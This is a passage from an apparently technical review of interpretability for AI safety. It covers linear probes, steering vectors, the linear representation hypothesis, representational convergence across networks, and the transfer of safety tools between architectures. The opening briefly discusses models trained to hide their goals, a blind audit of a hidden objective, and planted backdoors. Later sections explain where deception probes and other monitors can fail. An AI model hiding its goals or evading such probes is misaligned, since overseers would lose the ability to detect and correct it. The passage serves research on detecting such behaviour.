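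Another team could receive one of these agents without its training history and try to find its first goal from its activations. Their answer could then be checked against the recorded preferences. But anyone can discover these agents' goals by putting two objects in a maze, so agents trained to hide their goals would be a harder test. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes reinforcement learning of this kind, in which an agent may choose actions that fit several possible goals.

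Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a language model. They trained the model to have a hidden objective and tested eight auditing techniques on it in a blind audit, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026). No equivalent test or deception probe seems to have been published for an agent without language, although research on agents with planted backdoors may include something similar.

Such a probe would need deceptive and honest examples from the same network, because two networks trained separately may not use the same directions. Researchers could give an agent an extra input that is 1 when it earns rewards for misleading its opponent and 0 when it doesn't. This input would act as a prompt, but the probe might learn to detect only the input, much as the truth probes learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give. So the probe would also have to work on agents that learned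 to deceive without that input.

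## Does linearity come from the training objective or the residual stream?

A linear probe needs the concept to lie along a direction, however good its labels are. Many concepts do, in many kinds of network, and researchers have two main explanations. One is the training objective, because a language model turns its last activation into word probabilities with a linear step, so anything that affects the choice of word has to be linearly readable by that point. The other is the residual stream, because layers that all add to one vector can pass information through fixed directions in it.

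If linearity comes from the training objective, a network that chooses among many outputs should have linear concepts near its output, with or without skip connections, while a network that outputs a single number should have few guaranteed directions. If linearity comes from the residual stream, linear concepts should appear at many depths, whatever the network learns to predict, and they should weaken when researchers remove the skip connections.

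"Linearity" also needs a precise definition before anyone can explain it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linearity is testable only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The claim must also specify whether the network uses the concept or whether the concept can only be decoded.

### From odds to directions

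Let h be the activation that a language model passes to its output step, and let each token i have an output vector wᵢ. The softmax gives the token's probability as

P(i) = exp(wᵢ·h) / (exp(w₁·h) + exp(w₂·h) + …)

Dividing the probability of token 1 by that of token 2 cancels the denominators, and taking the logarithm leaves

log(P(1) / P(2)) = (w₁ − w₂)·h

The log-odds of any two tokens are therefore exactly linear in h. If a concept always shifts these log-odds by the same amount, it always moves h by the same distance along w₁ − w₂.

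This determines only one component of the movement. Suppose h has two entries, and the output vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is (2, 0). If changing "he" to "she" in the prompt raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, the first entry of h must rise by 2, but the second can change by any amount. Suppose the change also shouldn't affect the language of the answer, so the log-odds of "roi" (French for "king") over "king" must stay the same. If the output vector for "roi" minus the one for "king" is (1, 1), the two entries of the movement must add up to zero, so h must move by (2, −2).

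Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build a formal account from similar requirements in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They prove that if a concept such as gender has a single direction in the output vectors, that direction works as a linear probe for every pair of words that differ only in gender. A steering vector must also leave independent concepts unchanged when it changes the target concept.

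In the example, the probe direction is (1, 0) and the steering direction is (1, −1). Adding (2, 0) would raise the log-odds of "queen" by the intended 4, but it would also raise the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 2, making French output more likely. A suitable matrix converts one direction into the other, and Park and colleagues estimate it from how the output vectors vary across the vocabulary. The difference between the two directions is one reason a good probe can make a poor steering vector, even in the last layer.

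The account needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

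Some of the supporting evidence is also disputed. Both papers report that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. The objection applies to claims about the angles between concepts, but not to the log-odds equation.

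### Word vectors

The best-known example of linearity is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors of recurrent language models roughly satisfied

king − queen ≈ man − woman

The log-odds equation suggests why. If the odds of "king" against "queen" equal those of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves a person's gender open, then (king − queen)·h equals (man − woman)·h in all of those contexts. If h varies in enough directions across these contexts, the two differences must be the same vector.

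GloVe, a later method that also shows this arithmetic, learns word vectors directly from counts of which words appear together. It has no stack of layers, so it has no residual stream. The arithmetic is unreliable, though. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe got 75% of word analogies right on earlier tests but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. Real text won't always meet the strict condition on the odds.

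### The pull of gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) asks whether linearity could arise without that condition. In its model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word. A prompt such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of these concepts, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender.

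The answer depends on probabilities near zero. If the prompt has already established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should be almost impossible. A softmax can reach a probability of exactly zero only if the difference between two scores is infinite, so training keeps pushing the vectors further apart. In the simplest case, let v be the difference between two output vectors, and let w₁ and w₀ be the activations for a concept being on and off. Training then minimises

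exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v)

Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0) be fixed, so that gradient descent only increases the first entry of v. Suppose the difference v starts at (0.3, 0.8) for one word pair and at (0.2, −0.6) for another. These vectors point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.78. When both first entries have grown to 10, the vectors are (10, 0.8) and (10, −0.6), and their similarity is 0.99. They end up pointing in nearly the same direction because the component they share grows while the rest stays small.

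Jiang and colleagues prove that such differences become parallel in this simplified problem. If training also adjusts the activations, they also align with the output vectors, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equal in length. The proof doesn't cover the full training of a language model.

Their simulations are stronger evidence that linearity comes from the objective, because the simulated models have no layers, only a trainable vector for each context and each output. With three to seven concepts and randomly generated probabilities, the vector differences for a given concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. Linearity can therefore arise without any particular architecture. However, the team generated the data from separate yes-or-no concepts, so the result doesn't show that a concept with a more complicated structure would also become linear.

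They also tested LLaMA-2, a transformer. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages was more similar to the matching difference between output words than to unrelated differences. The similarities were lower than in the simulations.

### What the predictions determine

Identifiability theorems ask how far a model's predictions determine its internal representation. Suppose two language models give the same probabilities after every text, and their last activations, h and h′, both have d numbers. Every log-odds equation then has the same value in both models. Stacking d independent differences between output vectors into the rows of matrices U and U′ gives

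U·h = U′·h′

If U′ is invertible, then h′ = (U′)⁻¹·U·h. The two activations differ only by a linear map, so linear probes can read the same concepts in both models.

The same reasoning covers contrastive training, in which a network learns to pick an item's true match from several candidates, such as the right caption for a picture. The equations are the same if each candidate's score is a dot product and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

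The training objective alone can't determine lengths or angles, including whether two concepts are perpendicular. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or shear all the activations and make a compensating change to the output vectors without altering any prediction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they count as the same.

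These results don't explain why models represent a concept linearly. If both models stored a concept on a curve, the linear map would turn one curve into the other. Real models also never match exactly.

### Middle layers and smaller outputs

The log-odds equation applies only to the activation just before the output. Let G stand for all the layers between a middle activation and the last one:

log-odds = (w₁ − w₂)·G(h_mid)

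G can contain dozens of nonlinear layers, so this equation allows a network to store a concept on a curve halfway through and straighten it out later.

With a residual stream, the last activation is h_mid plus everything that later layers add. Ignoring the final normalisation, the log-odds become

(w₁ − w₂)·h_mid + (w₁ − w₂)·(later updates)

With skip connections, a middle layer can affect the odds directly by writing along w₁ − w₂. So both explanations can be true, with the training objective setting the directions at the end of the network and the skip connections making them available to earlier layers.

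Lee and colleagues find that in most published experiments, linearity is clearer in earlier layers than near the output. If the training objective were the whole explanation, linearity should be clearest there. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. A study of six traits, including refusal and sycophancy, found the best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

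The training objective also constrains activations less in networks with few outputs. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 possible output tokens, more than enough to constrain all 4,096 activation dimensions in its 7-billion-parameter version. The maze agent has five possible actions, whose log-odds constrain only four directions, and predicting a value would add a fifth. Yet in the Sokoban agent, which also has only a few possible moves, linear probes could decode the planned direction of movement for every square of the board.

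The Sokoban agent has no residual stream between layers either, so neither explanation accounts for it easily. Its memory adds updates over time, though, which may serve a similar purpose. The image classifiers AlexNet and InceptionV1 have neither a residual stream nor such a memory. Researchers still found directions for concepts such as stripes in their middle layers, so skip connections evidently aren't necessary for linear concepts.

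A third explanation is that networks store concepts linearly because reading them then takes little computation. A typical neuron computes ReLU(w·h + b), so it can detect in a single step a concept that lies along a direction. A concept stored as the product of two numbers, such as the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT, takes more computation to detect. This explanation applies to every layer of almost any network. Lee and colleagues trace the idea to Henighan and Olah but describe it as largely speculative.

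### How an edit survives

The residual stream has a clearer role in steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows a vector a·v from the layer where a researcher adds it to the last layer:

h_last = h + a·v + R(a)

Here R(a) is the sum of everything the later layers add, including any changes the edit causes in their outputs. Each layer normalises its input, so R(a) stays within a fixed limit however large a becomes.

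Suppose v has length 1. At a = 1, the later layers might write −0.8 along v, which leaves only 0.2 of the edit. But if they can never write more than 5 in total, at least 15 of the edit remains at a = 20. A strong enough edit therefore always reaches the last layer. However, a very large a·v is so much larger than the rest of the activation that every prompt gives nearly the same result after the final normalisation.

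*Chaos in reason* (2026) explains that normalisation removes the part of a change that only lengthens or shortens a layer's input, so the layer can't respond to it, while the skip path carries that part forward intact. An edit can still lose its effect when a later layer takes it as input. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Adding the layer-24 vector just after layer 25's input normalisation, instead of before it, removed most of the difference.

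### Removing the skip connections

The direct test is to remove or weaken the skip connections and see how the representations change. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with 16-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. For each layer, they found the input direction to which its weights respond most strongly, then measured the cosine similarity between these directions in adjacent layers. They used two activation functions, ReLU and the smoother GELU.

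| Skip connections | Activation function | Digits classified correctly | Similarity between adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ReLU | 97.6% | 0.96 |
| Yes | GELU | 97.5% | 0.96 |
| Yes | None | 90.9% | 0.26 |
| No | ReLU | 72.7% | 0.36 |
| No | GELU | 93.9% | 0.23 |

The ReLU network without skip connections trained badly, so its low similarity could reflect poor training. The GELU network is better evidence, because it was fairly accurate and its layers still didn't share a direction. Jeong and colleagues explain that skip connections pass nearly the same error signal to neighbouring layers, which pushes their weights the same way. The activation function then stops these directions from drifting. Without an activation function, training can rotate one layer's directions relative to the next and compensate elsewhere, with no effect on the output.

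This result supports the claim that skip connections help layers share directions. But Jeong and colleagues measured weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a concept such as "is a seven" became harder to probe or steer.

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found that a linear map predicts each transformer layer's output from the previous layer's almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.99. The similarity fell when they looked only at what each layer added to the residual stream. The score is high mostly because those additions are small, and a vector that hardly changes is easy to predict. The high score isn't evidence that the model represents concepts linearly, because a curved representation would still be curved after a linear map.

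One experiment did measure linear probes, and weaker skip connections improved them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, trained a vision transformer to fill in missing parts of images, with each layer computing

h(l+1) = α·h(l) + F(h(l))

The factor α fell steadily with depth to 0.6, so after twelve steps only about 5% of the original input would remain in the sum. The accuracy of a linear probe for the image's class rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose much more, from 27.4% to 63.9%.

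Zhang and colleagues suggest that full-strength skip connections keep copying low-level detail into the deeper layers. They also added connections that carry detail from the encoder to the decoder, so the change in α may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger skip connections always make concepts more linear.

Removing a skip connection also changes more than the flow of information. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) notes that the usual starting weights are chosen on the assumption that the skip path dominates early in training. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a 128-layer network became trainable only after a long skip connection was added around its first half, but probes then showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

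Language models can work with weaker skip connections. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters that learned where to weaken these connections, and they matched or beat the standard version on every benchmark. Probing and steering such models alongside the standard version would directly test whether linearity comes from the residual stream. None of these ablation studies tried concept steering.

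### Circles, frequencies and beliefs

Some concepts in language models don't lie along one direction, whatever the objective or architecture. Lee and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. An idealised version places day k at

(cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7))

Moving one day forward is then a rotation by about 51°, so the direction of the step depends on the starting day. The seven steps go all the way round the circle, so they add up to zero. A difference-of-means vector for "one day later" would be exactly zero and couldn't steer anything.

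Circular representations are consistent with the log-odds equation, so they are not strong evidence against the objective explanation. When the days of the week lie on a circle, the model only needs a linear score that is highest at Tuesday's point to predict "Tuesday", and the direction from the centre to that point provides one. The directions for all seven days fit in a plane, so each day is linearly readable, although "day of the week" as a whole needs two dimensions. The circle therefore refutes only the claim that every concept has a single direction.

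The training data may also matter. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, tested whether a linear map could turn a model's activation for a subject into its activation for a related object. This tended to work for relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Models can learn both kinds of relation well, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. The softmax and skip connections are the same in both cases. However, the correlation with frequency may not be causal.

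Width also influences linearity. Small GRUs stored lists by magnitude, while larger ones with the same kind of architecture and objective used separate directions.

Belief states offer a different reason for linearity. Suppose a hidden process with three states generates a sequence of tokens. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the probability of the next token is

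P(token) = 0.5·P(token | state 1) + 0.3·P(token | state 2) + 0.2·P(token | state 3)

This relationship is linear in the beliefs themselves, whereas the softmax equation is linear in the log-odds. Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that a linear map could recover these beliefs from a transformer's residual stream. Later work found similar geometry in recurrent networks, which suggests that the geometry depends more on the prediction task than on attention or skip connections.

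The beliefs can also contain more information than predicting the next token requires. If states 1 and 2 give the same next-token probabilities but lead to different tokens later, the distinction doesn't affect the current output. A recurrent network still has to store it for later predictions. The log-odds equation can't explain why that extra information would be represented linearly.

### Predicting costs and embeddings

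MuZero and joint-embedding world models don't output words from a vocabulary, so they need separate theories. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that, like MuZero, never reconstructs its observations. The learner predicts the total cost over several steps, where the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control inputs.

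Predicting several steps ahead can reveal variables that don't affect the current cost. Suppose the cost is the square of an object's position p, and its speed s is added to its position at each step. The current cost, p², doesn't depend on speed. The total over two steps is

p² + (p + s)²

which does. Tian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learner recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection, as long as every part of the state affects costs sooner or later. The drifting cloud that never affects MuZero's score fails this condition.

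The proof assumes that the true system is linear and that the encoder is a linear function of recent observations and actions. It shows that an encoder trained to predict costs can capture the right information, but it doesn't show that a deep network like MuZero's would arrange that information linearly in its latent states, as linear probes require.

Tian and colleagues also identify a problem that could affect probes. A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so a cost that depends only on length is the same whichever rotation the learner uses. If the model learns its dynamics by predicting costs only one step ahead, its predicted states may use different coordinates from its encoded ones. A probe trained on encoded states could then fail on predicted states that contain the same information. Their proposed remedies include predicting several steps ahead, as MuZero does.

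For joint-embedding models, the earlier theory guarantees recovery of the true variables up to a rotation if they are Gaussian. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) removes the rotation by using the agent's actions. If different actions change the variables in sufficiently different ways, its objective recovers each variable separately. A state with three variables would need at least seven such actions. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the state, so it wouldn't apply to a single image that doesn't show speed.

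Even this result doesn't guarantee linearity, because the model may represent a variable x as any invertible function of x. Suppose the latent entry is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the entry from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising x from 2 to 4 raises it only to 0.98. A probe could still separate high values from low ones with a threshold. A steering vector would move x in the right direction, but by an amount that depends on its starting value.

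## Do different networks converge on the same representations?

Two networks can store the same concept along different directions. To reuse one network's probe or steering vector in the other, a researcher therefore needs to know how the two networks' activations relate. An exact match in structure isn't enough, as the four film reviews from the start can show.

### A rotation that breaks a perfect probe

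In that example, the probe with w = (2, 1) and b = −5.5 classified all four reviews correctly from the activations of one network, which we can call A. Suppose network B has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Review | Activation in A | Activation in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 1.5 | −4.5 |
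| Favourable | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | 3.5 | −8.5 |
| Hostile | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Hostile | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −1.5 | −8.5 |

The distances between the reviews are the same in both networks. Yet A's probe classifies every review in B as hostile, and changing its threshold wouldn't help, because each favourable review has the same score as a hostile one. A's steering vector also fails in B. The right probe for B has weights (−1, 2), and adding A's vector (2, 1) changes that probe's score by −2 + 2 = 0. An SAE trained on A would fail on B too, because its encoder projects activations onto A's directions.

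Two reviews are enough to learn the map. Since (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), the vector (0, 1) must become (−1, 3) − 3·(0, 1) = (−1, 0). This map also converts the other two reviews correctly, and it turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2), which works in B both as a probe and as a steering vector. Learning the map doesn't require labels for which reviews are favourable. Models with thousands of dimensions need far more text, but they don't need labels for the concept either.

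If B stretches the activations instead, probes and steering vectors must be converted differently. Suppose (x, y) becomes (2x, y). A probe with weights (2, 1) then needs weights (1, 1) to give the same output, while the steering vector (2, 1) becomes (4, 1).

### Four ways to measure similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products between activations. After subtracting each network's average activation, let K(i, j) be the dot product for inputs i and j in one network and L(i, j) the dot product in the other. Then

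CKA = ΣK·L / √(ΣK² · ΣL²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. Rotating a network doesn't change its dot products, so A and B score a perfect 1. But the directions with the most variation dominate the score. Suppose one network has two unrelated directions with variances 10 and 1, and another network has only the first. Their CKA is 100 / √(101 × 100) = 0.995, even though one concept is missing altogether.

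Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network and calculates the share that appear on both lists. A and B again score 1. The score depends on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. The test also becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows, because there are more candidates for each place on the list.

Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned linear map. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the mapped activations. However, the map could lose a concept without lowering the score if the task doesn't require that concept.

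Feature matching pairs SAE features from two networks that are active on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues did this for Pythia and Mamba, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matched features can point in any direction, and later layers may use them differently.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The paper compares images and text to those shadows.

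The hypothesis builds on earlier stitching results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together convolutional networks trained on different image datasets and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Huh and colleagues then compared the representations of 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more similar to one another than weaker models were.

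Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision models, using captions and pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. The highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours for each item. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a major difference.

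They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. For contrastive learners, which learn to recognise observations that occur close together, they also derive what the networks would converge on:

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ) + constant

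The logarithm measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would if they were unrelated. If snow appears in 10% of scenes, skis in 5% and both in 4%, the ratio is 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. If every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, these frequencies are the same in both, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. Once each network's average vector is subtracted, the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection, like A and B.

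Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out most of the picture. They suggest that networks converge only as far as their inputs share information, and found better agreement with more detailed captions. The derivation also doesn't cover agents that learn from rewards.

### Inflated scores and coarse agreement

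*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. For unrelated random activations with d numbers each, measured on n inputs, the similarity score CKA averages roughly d / (n + d). That is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n, the highest ratio in the paper's repeat of the Platonic comparison. Real activations vary less evenly, so their baseline should be lower, but not zero. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which can raise the scores of deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

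To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the score many times, and found a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. They then rescaled each score above τ:

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 falls to 0.2. After this correction, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

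Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, but in a large one it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

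Agreement between two image models, or between two text models, fell much less in the larger collections. Given long captions of ImageNet pictures, six language models ranked the similarities within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the original trend, because their agreement with vision models levels off as their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rise.

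Similarity can also come from a shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three text-generating transformers than between any of them and the encoder of FLAN-T5, whose attention runs in both directions. Nearest-neighbour overlap didn't show this difference. The paper tentatively attributes the remaining similarity mainly to shared training data, but it can't rule out other explanations. Most large language models learn from overlapping web text, so similarity between them can't show whether they have converged on reality or only on that text.

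### Comparing directions instead of positions

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the critics measured the wrong thing. It tests whether the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in two models. It first rescales each model's activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then fits one rotation on some inputs and tests it on others.

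Shang and colleagues compared the steps between concepts in 44 vision and language transformers. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for mixed pairs. Untrained networks scored near zero, so a shared design can't explain these results. The mixed score is modest, since 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, compared with 24 degrees for 0.91. They also found that each model has a component that doesn't align with the other models.

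The reply and the criticism disagree less than it seems, since both find strong agreement within one type of input and partial agreement between images and text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and the property they measured, which would explain some of the dispute. For anyone who wants to reuse a safety tool on another network, whether the tool still works there matters more than how similar the representations are.

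### Moving tools between models

The easiest transfers are between different sizes of the same model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion version, using a linear map fitted only on the models' output vectors for tokens. In most cases, the moved vectors had effects similar to those of the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted its maps on activations instead and steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with vectors from a smaller model.

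*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also moved tools between models of different sizes. A transferred steering vector could make a model answer in another language without being instructed to. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Vectors for following format instructions did worse. SAE features for meaning, rather than text structure, tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

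Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved vectors between families of language models, all of them transformers. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated vectors achieved 92% of the steering effect of vectors moved with an unrestricted linear map.

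The rotation also worked between text and images. A vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama, which was trained only on text, made a vision-language model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Similar vectors also steered image classifiers trained without any text. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the vector changed the receiving network's output. But these vectors promote single words or image classes, so the results don't show that a vector for honesty would transfer too. The lens that Wang and Reid built for Mamba's memory uses similar averages, so the same test between Mamba and a transformer should be possible.

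In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) come closest to a test across architectures. They moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the last from a family of hybrid models. They fitted the linear maps on neutral text and used separate rules for probes and steering vectors, as the stretching example requires.

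The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.90 and chance is 0.5, a moved probe that keeps 81% scores 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.82. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. All three models have a residual stream, so the result doesn't extend to networks without one.

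### Maps without pairs and shared dictionaries

All these maps need paired data, meaning the same text or words in both models. Koepke and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who translate between embedding spaces without pairs by using cycle consistency. This requires each vector to return to its starting point when it is translated to the other space and back. Cycle consistency alone can't identify the right map, because rotating A's activations by any angle and then rotating them back also satisfies it, so the translated vectors must also have the same overall distribution as the real ones in the other space. Koepke and colleagues caution that results of this kind come from restricted settings and haven't scaled to realistic collections of images and text.

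A shared SAE can match features across vision models during training. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the same set of active features has to reconstruct every model's activations. Since training encourages shared features, finding them isn't strong evidence of convergence. A better test is whether the shared SAE reconstructs each model's activations about as well as a separate SAE would. Evidence from individual neurons avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues (2023), who found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of separately trained vision models.

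### Brains and models

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that artificial networks resemble brains, including 2014 work linking a vision network's performance to its similarity to the visual system. If better models are converging on a representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, larger and more broadly trained models should resemble brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests this prediction. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) examines networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp with precise timing.

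Researchers often compare a model with the brain by using regression to predict brain recordings from the model's activations. Suppose a person sees 200 pictures and the model has 1,000 numbers per picture. A regression can then fit all 200 recordings exactly, even if the numbers are random, so only its predictions for new pictures count as evidence. Gröger and colleagues cite findings that such regressions can inflate similarity scores, and that the choice of measure can change which model is rated most similar to the brain.

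A genuine match could also have a simple cause. *The Platonic Brain* notes that concepts that appear in similar linguistic contexts tend to produce similar brain responses, and language models learn from those contexts. That would explain why brains and language models both represent "dog" and "cat" similarly, but it wouldn't show that they use the information in the same way.

### What a safety team could reuse

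If two language models are related by a roughly linear map, a team can use unlabelled text to transfer a probe from one to the other, then check it on a small labelled set. This takes less work than collecting thousands of new examples of honest and dishonest answers. The evidence also makes it reasonable to look for common concepts such as sentiment in a new language model, even one with some recurrent layers.

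A map may work less well for rare concepts, and many of the behaviours that safety teams look for are rare. A map can only be accurate for directions that vary in the text used to fit it. If the two reviews used to fit the map from A to B had been at (1, 0) and (3, 0), they could not have determined where (0, 1) should go. Neutral text could similarly lack variation along a direction for deception, and the map's average error would still look small. The poorer transfer for less common languages is consistent with this. The fitting text should therefore include the behaviour in question, which requires some of the work that the map was meant to save.

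Agents with different data and goals have even less reason to converge. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system can use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) likewise argues that the variety of tasks drives convergence. Convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026).

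Two agents can play the same game equally well and still store different information. A probe for the background cloud in the earlier example could work on Dreamer, but if a MuZero agent had discarded information about the cloud, no map between the two agents' representations could make the probe work on it.

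## Which safety tools depend on the transformer?

Some safety tools depend on parts of the transformer that newer architectures change or remove. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have adapted several tools to Mamba, RWKV and vision-language models "with varying success". How far a tool can transfer depends on what it requires of the network.

### What each tool needs

The table shows what nine tools need besides access to the activations. "Helps" means the tool can work without that part of the network but may work less well.

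| Tool | Attention | Skip connections | Output vocabulary | Labels made with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | No | No |
| Probe for misuse or deception | No | No | No | Usually |
| Steering along a refusal or persona direction | No | Helps | No | Usually |
| Jacobian lens | No | Helps | Yes | No |
| Tuned lens | No | Helps | Yes | No |
| Logit lens | No | Yes | Yes | No |
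| Model that describes activations in words | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | In its usual form | In its usual form | No | No |
| Attention-head edit | Yes | No | No | No |

A probe or an SAE needs only a network's activations, so researchers have been able to use both on image classifiers and game-playing networks. A deception probe is harder to use on such networks because its labels usually come from written instructions.

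Steering also needs labelled examples, and even a transformer may produce too few of them. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) built a difference-of-means refusal direction for Qwen2.5-7B from 434 refusals. It couldn't build one for a Mistral model, because only five of that model's 15,160 responses were refusals. Skip connections help steering by carrying the added vector to later layers, but edits to the Sokoban agent's plans worked without skip connections.

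By skipping the later layers, the logit lens treats them as if they changed nothing, as *U-Space* (2026) explains. That is a reasonable approximation only when each layer adds a small update to a shared stream. Where the tuned lens uses a learned map, the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), uses an average derivative. Ignoring normalisation, it computes

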